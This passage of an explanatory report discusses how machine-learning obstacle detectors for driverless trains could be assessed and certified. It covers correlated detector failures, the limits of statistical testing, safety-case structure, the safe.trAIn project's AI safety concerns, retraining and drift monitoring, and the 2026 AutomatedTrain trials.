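| FCOS and SSD, the best pair | 7.1% | About 4% |
| Five detectors with different architectures | 4.4% | Less than 0.1% |

Adding a second detector with a different architecture roughly halved the errors, and adding three more halved them again. Two detectors from the same family were hardly better than one. Even with different architectures, the improvement was far smaller than multiplying the error rates would have predicted.

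Nagao and Machida also tried feeding one detector images from several cameras mounted 30 or 60 centimetres apart. The shared errors fell only from 19.4% to 15.5% with two cameras, and to 9.7% with five. A second camera beside the first protects against a broken lens, but it captures mostly the same view.

These percentages do not transfer directly to a railway. The detectors were general-purpose models with high error rates, the scenes were simulated streets, and the errors include false alarms and badly placed boxes as well as misses. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), another empirical study of joint failures, also limits its conclusions to the datasets and models it covers. But a supplier who multiplies error rates needs an overlap thousands of times smaller than any in this table, and should have to demonstrate it on railway data.

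Buying the networks from different suppliers does not guarantee that they will fail independently either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, reviews experiments with models from several vendors. In one experiment, a majority vote among three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a useful gain but only a factor of three. The paper attributes shared errors to overlapping training data, common base models and common tests. It also cites a finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If this also holds for obstacle detectors, adding a second network will help less as networks improve, even though each network will miss fewer obstacles.

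Gleirscher and colleagues favour a conventional second channel because it avoids shared training data, but it may be a much weaker detector. In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, two classical methods reached accuracies of 85% and 88.6%, against 99.6% for the neural network. The task was not obstacle detection, but a similar gap is plausible there, because developers turned to neural networks when conventional image processing proved inadequate.

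Combining different types of sensor is the most promising approach in principle. A lidar scanner supplies its own light, so it works in darkness that blinds a camera, and radar works in fog that stops both. But the sensors can still fail together. A mast can hide a person from every sensor on the front of the train, and if the developers never thought of someone lying between the rails, they probably left that case out of the training data for all the sensors. Nagao and Machida varied models and camera positions but not sensor types, so their results do not show how much a railway would gain. Measuring the gain would require recording the same staged encounters with all the sensors and counting how often they all miss the person or obstacle.

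A tester would need about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss to show directly that six channels jointly miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million. Multiplying the channels' individual miss rates gives that figure without the test, but it assumes the result that the test would check.

### Can a measured error rate count as integrity?

A trained network's mistakes are systematic failures, which the failure rates calculated under the railway standards do not cover. Gleirscher and colleagues and Peleska and colleagues both acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. They conclude that nobody can certify their detector under the European railway standards alone, and they propose adding ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for errors left over from training. It is disputed whether an assessor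 should accept a statistical error rate at all.

Supporters can point out that a systematic fault still produces failures at some rate. The train meets obstacles unpredictably, so there is a well-defined probability that the next one will be of a kind the network misses. The alternative is to prescribe a set of techniques, but only expert judgement links those techniques to a failure rate, whereas a measured miss rate at least concerns the failure to detect an obstacle, which can kill people.

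Critics argue that the measured failure rate depends on the test conditions as much as on the network. A relay's failure rate changes with temperature and load in known ways that engineers can allow for. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a detector's miss rate changes when a school opens beside the line or passengers start wearing dark winter coats. A test result therefore holds only for a mix of encounters similar to the one in the test.

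An average miss rate can also hide a group of people whom the detector never recognises. Suppose 0.5% of the people on a line use wheelchairs, and the network misses all of them and nobody else. Its average miss rate is then 0.5%, which meets a 1% target. Unlike a random hardware fault, which would put everyone at equal risk, this fault would endanger only wheelchair users, and it would recur at every encounter until someone corrected it. If a railway discovered the fault after an accident, it could hardly justify keeping the trains running by pointing out that the average still met the target.

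The other objection concerns very low failure rates. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by statistical testing, because the tests would take far too long. They extended the argument to redundant software, because multiplying the failure rates of several versions is valid only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating this at such low rates would take just as much testing. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a system has run for a certain time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing.

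These arguments give strong reason to doubt the figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The analysis behind it is careful and correctly shows what six independent channels would achieve, but no feasible test could confirm that the channels are independent enough. The arguments do not rule out a claim that a detector misses at most one obstacle in 100 or 1,000. A few hundred or a few thousand independent encounters, respectively, can support such a claim, provided they resemble encounters on the line.

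An assessor can reasonably ask for separate results for each important group, so that a good average does not hide poor results in one of them. Five kinds of people in four light conditions make 20 groups. Showing a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 in every group would take about 60,000 encounters in total, while showing one in 100 would take about 6,000. The supplier could set stricter targets for the most common groups and looser ones for the rest, as long as the total risk stays tolerable.

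Even a complete set of results would not qualify the detector as a SIL 3 function, because a SIL also requires evidence about the development process. A supplier that has only the measured rate should report it as a miss rate per encounter under stated conditions and combine it with the obstacle rate for the line in the risk calculation.

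## Arguing the case and getting approval

The safety case for a driverless train with a learned obstacle detector has to combine two kinds of evidence. The ATP and the brakes have conventional safety cases and a SIL, while the detector has test results, records of how its developers chose the data and trained the network, and an argument that this evidence is enough. The assessor has to judge a claim about the whole train, for example that on a given line it will fail to stop for an avoidable obstacle no more than once in ten million hours.

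### Joining the two kinds of evidence

Suppliers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram with the main claim at the top. Lines lead down to smaller claims, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. For the driverless train, the branches might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The train brakes when ATP receives a valid stop request | Safety cases for ATP and the brakes | EN 50126, EN 50716, and EN 50129 for ATP |
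| The detector's messages arrive undamaged and on time | Interface definition, safety codes, non-interference | EN 50159, EN 50716 |
| The detector finds obstacles early enough | Miss rate per encounter, evidence about data and training | No railway standard |
| The train runs only in conditions the tests covered | Conventional software that limits speed or stops the train | EN 50716 |
| Obstacles are no more frequent than assumed | Accident and near-miss records, fences, inspections | Duty of the operator |

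All five claims have to be true for the main claim to hold. If an assessor is 95% confident in each and the doubts are unrelated, the confidence that all five are true is only about 77%. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) recommends managing such uncertainties explicitly, because few claims about a learned component are simply true or false. It also advises suppliers to write the safety case while they design the system, when they can still change the architecture to strengthen a weak branch of the argument.

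The risk calculation combines the detector's miss rate, the frequency of obstacles and the ATP's failure rate. Suppose tests show that the detector misses at most one obstacle in 100, and trains on the line meet one obstacle in 100,000 hours. The detector then misses at most one obstacle in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. An ATP that fails dangerously at 10⁻⁹ per hour adds at most 1% to this figure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the detector, so calling the train's response to obstacles SIL 4 because its ATP is SIL 4 would be misleading.

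The conditions assumed for the miss rate, such as maximum speed, weather and obstacle frequency, become safety-related application conditions for the operator.

### Adding UL 4600 for perception

Haxthausen and colleagues propose keeping the CENELEC standards for everything except perception, and adding ANSI/UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, for perception. They tried this as a thought experiment on their own design. In that design, conventional software controls the train, and two channels, one conventional and one using machine learning, monitor the track.

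UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address. It does not recommend specific technologies or methods (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*), so the supplier has to choose them and defend the choice. EN 50716, by contrast, offers approved combinations of techniques.

The evaluation by Haxthausen and colleagues has three steps. The first is to list the hazards each autonomous function could cause and specify a response. For example, if the obstacle detector reports a failure, the train makes an emergency stop and continues only in a degraded mode.

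The second step is to work out what autonomy means for the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work. In this design, a train that has dropped to remote or manual control cannot return to autonomous running until someone resets the controller.

In the third step, the supplier examines every stage from sensing to braking. Conventional standards cover most of the stages, which leaves perception. For the learned channel, the supplier would have to show, among other things, that:

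- The test images cover every type of object in the ODD and are separate from the training images.
- Errors are spread evenly over the types of object, including people in wheelchairs.
- The network gives the right answer for the right reason. It should recognise a child by size and face, for instance, and not by the doll the child is carrying.
- The network copes with objects that nobody listed, such as a piece of furniture on a platform.

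Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains, metros and trams with this design could be certified. They think a train that relied only on learned perception could not currently be certified, because railways have far fewer images than carmakers, which makes estimates of error rates less trustworthy.

Their conclusion depends on both channels being "free of systematic errors", the condition under which they treat the channels as independent and multiply the failure probabilities. This condition is hard to meet because a trained network's misses are systematic failures, and nobody knows how to remove them all. UL 4600 provides a way to include the learned channel in the safety case, but the supplier still has to measure how often both channels fail together.

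### What ISO 21448 contributes

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers equipment that works as designed but is still dangerous because the design is inadequate for the situation. For example, a neural network might fail to recognise a person under a large umbrella even though the camera is clean and the computer runs correctly. A conventional fault analysis could overlook this case because nothing has broken. Developers who follow ISO 21448 reduce the risk from the situations they know about and search for ones they have not yet thought of.

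Haxthausen and colleagues cite the standard to support the claim that safety depends on complete and unbiased training data, but they do not evaluate their design against it. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues apply its ideas in the German safe.trAIn project. They extend fault trees to include deficiencies, so a broken camera and a neural network that fails in low sun both appear as causes of the same failure to detect a pedestrian. This helps analysts see which hazards the SIL evidence covers and which need other evidence.

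### The 22 concerns of safe.trAIn

Haxthausen and colleagues rely mainly on architecture, whereas the safe.trAIn project based its argument on the ways machine learning can go wrong. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe the method in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", which are underlying AI-specific problems that may make a system less safe. The supplier then argues that it has sufficiently mitigated each one.

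Each concern is too abstract to test, so the team breaks it into sub-goals for the particular train and line. For each sub-goal, it writes a verifiable requirement, usually with a threshold. It then assigns the requirement to the phase of development or operation in which a test, measurement or review can produce the evidence.

These phases belong to what the project calls a safe MLOps process. MLOps is the practice of developing, releasing and monitoring machine learning software in a continuous cycle. The safe version combines this cycle with the life cycle of EN 50126 and adds an independent safety assessment before each release. Software can run many of the tests and add the results to the safety case, but experts still have to interpret some of them, such as three-dimensional histograms that describe data quality.

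Zeller and Schnitzer report the following outcome for the 22 concerns:

| Type of evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Measurements on the data | Discriminatory bias; wrong labels; insufficient representation; poor division into training and test data |
| Tests of the trained network | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate ODD; poorly planned performance requirements; poor development records; lack of transparency; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor design choices |
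| Established software practice | Integration problems |
| Tests of the whole system | AI-related hardware problems; problems with operational data |
| Mitigation not demonstrated | Gap between synthetic and real data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

The project therefore identified usable methods for 17 concerns, left four open and set one aside. The first open concern is the gap between synthetic and real images. Researchers can measure it, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows it to be small enough. The second is corner cases, rare or extreme situations within the ODD. The project lacked a method for finding them and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes in service. The third is uncertainty, which the project did not work on. The fourth is data drift, a change in what the cameras see. Methods for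 detecting it exist in the literature, but the project had not applied them to its train.

Concept drift means that the correct answer for the same input changes. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it irrelevant because people will not evolve noticeably during the lifetime of a regional train. That is reasonable for recognising people, but rules can change faster. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues list new legislation as a reason for retraining. If a new rule required trains to brake for animals that they are currently allowed to hit, the correct answer for a picture of a deer on the track would change.

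For the 17 concerns that have a usable method, a supplier knows what kind of evidence to collect, but still has to collect it and show that it meets the thresholds.

### From concern to evidence: fog

The concern "lack of robustness" shows how the method works and where it requires judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that fog and heavy rain matter for a regional train but hardly for a vehicle inside a factory. The figures in this example are illustrative.

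| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Concern | Lack of robustness |
| Sub-goal | The detector still finds people on the track when fog limits visibility to 300 metres |
| Verifiable requirement | At up to 55 km/h, it misses at most 1% of people before the last point at which the train can stop |
| First method | Add artificial fog to recorded encounters during model verification |
| Second method | Stage encounters with dummies in real fog during field tests |
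| Evidence | About 300 independent encounters without a miss, for 95% confidence |

With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a train at 55 km/h needs about 197 metres to stop. That leaves the detector about 100 metres, or just under 7 seconds, to find a person who becomes visible at 300 metres. To support this requirement, another branch of the safety case has to show that something on the train measures the visibility and enforces the lower speed.

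The 1% threshold looks like a direct consequence of safe.trAIn's target of one miss in 100 demands, but that target is an average over all conditions. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog, and the detector misses 0.8% of people the rest of the time. It could then miss 4.8% of people in fog and still meet the 1% target overall:

0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 4.8% = 1%

The supplier needs only about 60 encounters without a miss to demonstrate a limit of 4.8%. Both limits are consistent with the project's target, but the stricter one takes five times as much testing and protects people in fog nearly five times as well.

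Thresholds for measures less directly linked to accidents are even harder to justify. For example, a team might require that artificial fog lower the share of people detected in single images by no more than five percentage points. Nobody can calculate the right number from the tolerable hazard rate, because the effect of such a drop on whole encounters is unknown. Zeller and Schnitzer accept that such thresholds need expert judgement, and recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set them together. It would be sensible for these experts to set the thresholds and record their reasons before anyone sees the test results, because developers may otherwise be tempted to choose a number that their detector already meets.

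In this example, a supplier will probably rely heavily on artificial fog, because real fog is rare and hard to schedule. The robustness result is then only as strong as the evidence that artificial fog affects the network in the same way as real fog. The gap between synthetic and real data is one of the four concerns that safe.trAIn could not show to be mitigated, so these open concerns can undermine some of the 17 that appear to be settled.

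### Whether a complete list amounts to a SIL

Meeting every requirement on the list would not give the detector a SIL. Zeller and Schnitzer say that lists of concerns are not meant to be complete, and advise teams to add any concerns that a particular use reveals. They also discuss a safety case by Borg and colleagues for a pedestrian detection system in cars. Although the system's ODD was very restricted, the safety argument was huge, and it was still unclear whether the argument was complete and detailed enough.

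The 22 concerns on the list are also the same whether the target is SIL 1 or SIL 4, whereas EN 50716 specifies which techniques a developer needs at each SIL. Röhrig, of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, likewise writes in the project's partner report that no package of measures for AI corresponds to a particular SIL, so each supplier has to show that its own measures are effective enough for the SIL it needs.

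Equipment developed using tables like those in EN 50716 has run for decades, while no learned obstacle detector has a comparable record. This weakens one possible defence of the list, that the EN 50716 tables also began as expert judgement.

Thomas and Conrad are cautiously optimistic about what a supplier can achieve for the network alone. They suggest dividing the ODD into many small parts, each with its own requirements, training examples and tests. One part might cover people standing on straight track in light fog by day. A reviewer could then trace a requirement to a set of examples and a test result, which would restore some of the traceability that EN 50716 expects. The tests would still not show how much of the network they had exercised.

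They estimate that such measures, together with good evidence about the training data, might bring a learned component to something like Basic Integrity or an initial SIL. A higher level would require additions to the architecture, such as a conventional checker or a second, different detector. They do not support this judgement of potential with a measured failure rate.

### What the assessors found

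TÜV Rheinland reviewed safe.trAIn's example safety case as an assessor would. Because TÜV Rheinland was also a project partner and had led the work on the safety requirements, the review was a trial of the method, not the independent assessment that a real train would need. Missing test data delayed the project, and the finished safety case became available only near the end.

Röhrig reports that the project could not fully prove that its measures were effective. The argument was unconvincing in several places, perhaps because of limited resources and data. Its weaknesses included the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, and doubts about whether the tests were representative and large enough to be statistically meaningful.

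Another weakness concerned heatmaps, images that highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. Developers use them to check whether the network has recognised a person by shape or by something irrelevant in the background. Röhrig found that the interpretation of a heatmap depends heavily on who is looking at it. This is also a problem for Haxthausen and colleagues, who want a test to fail if the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because two assessors could look at the same heatmap and disagree about the reason.

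The project did not examine the qualification of its software tools. Machine learning depends on many tools whose output people cannot fully check. Röhrig says these tools often belong to class T3, which has the strictest requirements. For example, a fault in a labelling tool could remove every partly hidden person from the training data without triggering an error message. The project also considered two dissimilar detection paths but did not build them, and it remained unclear whether combining the existing components improved overall performance.

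The assessors also had to change the structure of the safety case. In EN 50129, section 2 of the technical safety report explains why the system works correctly, and section 3 covers what happens when something fails. A network that runs without a fault but misses a person fits neither section well. The project therefore added a "section 2½" about uncertainties in the system's behaviour, especially dangerous errors that testers had found but developers could not correct.

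With conventional software, a developer who finds a dangerous error can normally locate and fix it. Röhrig explains that developers have only limited control over what a network learns, so correcting one error may have unwanted side effects. Suppose tests show that a detector misses people lying between the rails at night. If retraining does not solve the problem, section 2½ would have to describe it and justify running the train anyway, perhaps with a lower speed limit at night.

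When assessing a conventional system, the assessor mostly checks compliance with established rules, but Röhrig says that the result for a learned component depends much more on the assessor's own expertise. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same detector, which is a risk for both suppliers and passengers.

Röhrig still considers the basic method promising if a supplier applies it more thoroughly and precisely. But the procedure was tailored to this one application, so other projects cannot adopt it unchanged, and each will need its own safety argument.

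### Retraining after approval

An assessor approves a particular version of a detector. If the detector's network kept learning in service, the train would soon be running a version nobody had assessed. Haxthausen and colleagues therefore advise against learning in operation. They treat retraining as maintenance, after which the network needs a new evaluation before it returns to service.

A supplier can freeze a version by recording the weights, the software that runs them and the data used for training and testing. A checksum of the weights lets staff confirm that every train carries the approved version.

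Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues expect frequent updates, with retraining prompted by anomalies that appear in service, changes in the train's surroundings, and new laws or mandatory tests. Railways normally update safety software only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long. If a detector is found to miss a certain group of people, the railway needs a safe way to operate until the new version is ready, such as running trains more slowly or putting a member of staff in the cab.

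A better average is not enough reason to release a new version. Suppose the old version missed 10 of 1,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 6. The new version may have corrected eight misses and introduced four. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur by chance about 39% of the time. The assessor should also look at the four new misses individually, because if all four involve children, the new version may be worse in the cases that matter most.

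How much the supplier has to reassess depends on the change. The following are reasonable minimum requirements, not rules from a standard:

| Change | What needs reassessment |
|---|---|
| New weights, same interface | Training data, miss rates for every group, comparison with the old version |
| New processor or mathematical library | Response times, and whether the outputs match the old ones |
| New type of camera | All of the above, plus alignment, time stamps and whether old recordings are still valid tests |
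| Higher speed | Stopping distance, detection distance and miss rates at the new distance |
| New line | Obstacle frequency, coverage of the ODD and the target itself |

In the first case, the safety evidence for the ATP remains valid if the interface stays the same. Reusing earlier evidence about the detector is harder, and Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues list it among the open challenges. EU law counts the combined effect of earlier small changes, so a series of monthly updates could require a full risk assessment even if each one seems minor.

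### Shadow running and drift monitoring

Before a new version of the detector controls a train, the supplier can run it in shadow mode. The detector receives live images and its decisions are recorded, but it cannot apply the brakes. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues put shadow mode between laboratory tests and field tests in which the software controls the train. The field tests are necessary because shadow mode does not show whether the train responds correctly to the detector.

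Shadow running is a good way to measure false alarms, since nearly every image on an ordinary day shows a clear track. It is much slower at measuring misses. If each train meets one obstacle every 10,000 hours, a fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to meet the 300 obstacles needed to demonstrate a 1% miss rate, assuming the system missed none of them.

To identify the detector's misses, someone also has to know that an obstacle was there. In shadow mode, the driver's braking and use of the horn provide a useful but incomplete record of obstacles. Without a driver, the railway may not learn that the detector missed a person who stepped aside in time. It could have people review a sample of the recordings, or compare the detector with other sensors, but either method may miss the same obstacles as the detector.

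According to Zeller and Schnitzer, a drift monitor would have to detect both significant changes in the images and a significant loss of performance, automatically and in real time. The first is easier because software can detect that images have become darker or that the network's confidence is lower than it was last month. To measure a loss of performance, it would need the correct answers, which are not available while the train is running.

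The amount of change in the images is an unreliable guide to whether the detector has got worse. Fresh snow alters every pixel but may make people easier to see, while a new fashion for grey coats would barely affect the overall statistics but might cause more misses. If the safety case relies on the monitor to stop the train in unfamiliar conditions, the monitor performs a safety function and needs its own target and evidence.

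### Trials up to late 2026

The most prominent recent trial is AutomatedTrain, a German research project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about 42.6 million euros of federal funding. The partners were Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company DB InfraGO and seven others. The project's goal was to demonstrate technical feasibility on two prototype trains, according to *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* by Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme.

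Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) reports that one of the two trains, a Siemens Mireo, drove without a driver from a siding to a platform and back at Siemens's Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre. An operations centre sent the driving commands. The train prepared itself, ran its own checks and travelled at up to 40 km/h while its sensors monitored the track. It could respond to obstacles by sounding the horn or braking. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a train needs about 110 metres to stop from 40 km/h, compared with 607 metres from 100 km/h.

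The second train, a class 430 of the Stuttgart S-Bahn, carried a Bosch obstacle detector on the regular network. The detector ran in shadow mode, so it gathered data in real traffic without controlling the train.

The partners presented the project on 8 September 2026 at a site of the railway company HVLE in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Siemens does not say in its announcement, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, who supervised the driverless runs or under what authorisation they took place. It names no SIL or certificate, and mentions groundwork for later approval. Siemens also describes AVVO, a safety-related platform that controls functions such as braking and puts the train into a safe state after a malfunction, which is a different task from recognising a person on the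 track.

An independent assessor, TÜV Süd, assessed the system architecture and the requirements, but the project followed only the first five of the twelve phases in EN 50126, which end with dividing the requirements among the subsystems. Design, validation and acceptance come in later phases. The partners also specified a safe high-performance computer for such trains, as a basis for developing one.

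The head of Siemens' rail infrastructure business said the project showed that fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, also reports that the project demonstrated GoA 4 on regular infrastructure. The tests that Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes support a narrower claim, because the train drove itself only at low speed in a test centre, and a different detector monitored the track on a public network without controlling anything.

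Claij also mentions an earlier Dutch trial, in 2023, when the manufacturer CAF and the operator NS ran a Sprinter train without passengers between the De Vork yard and Groningen station, a few kilometres apart. Haxthausen and colleagues reported in 2022 that SNCF ran its experiments in France at up to 25 km/h under a driver's supervision.

The mining company Rio Tinto has gone much further, running driverless freight trains since 2019 on a network of about 1,500 kilometres, after ten years of work. Haxthausen and colleagues say the remaining challenge is to repeat this on busy lines in towns and countryside, where trains are far more likely to meet people. Rio Tinto's record is therefore only weak evidence for detecting pedestrians on a European regional line, although it is good evidence for driverless operation on the company's own network.

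### What a certificate covers

In September 2025, Röhrig wrote that TÜV Rheinland knew of no obstacle detection system that completely took over the driver's lookout. The company had also not heard of significant progress elsewhere on AI in safety-critical railway functions during the safe.trAIn project. A year later, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom wrote that railways still regularly used AI only for tasks that safety does not depend on. These statements don't rule out a certificate for a narrower learned function in Europe or Asia, so a buyer offered a "certified AI system" has to check what the certificate covers.

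Red Hat, a software company in the AutomatedTrain project, makes a Linux-based In-Vehicle Operating System. The certification company exida certified it to ASIL B under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. ASIL is the automotive counterpart of a SIL, but the levels are not interchangeable. The certificate covers the operating system as a component developed for assumed uses rather than for a particular vehicle. It does not cover a neural network that runs on the operating system, and it is not a railway approval.

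The following hypothetical descriptions could all appear in a brochure for an AI obstacle detector:

| Certified item | What the certificate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 computer for AI applications | The computer runs programs correctly or goes to a safe state | Whether the network recognises people |
| SIL 4 controller for AI outputs | The controller applies its rules correctly | Dangerous outputs that satisfy the rules |
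| SIL 2 communication module | Messages arrive undamaged and on time | Whether the messages are true |
| SIL 2 obstacle detection function | Detection, under the conditions on the certificate | Other lines, speeds, weather and versions |

Only the last of these would cover the learned function. The buyer would still need the assessor's report to see how the supplier justified using machine learning under EN 50716, what miss rate it demonstrated, and for which groups of people. The certificate should identify the exact version of the weights.
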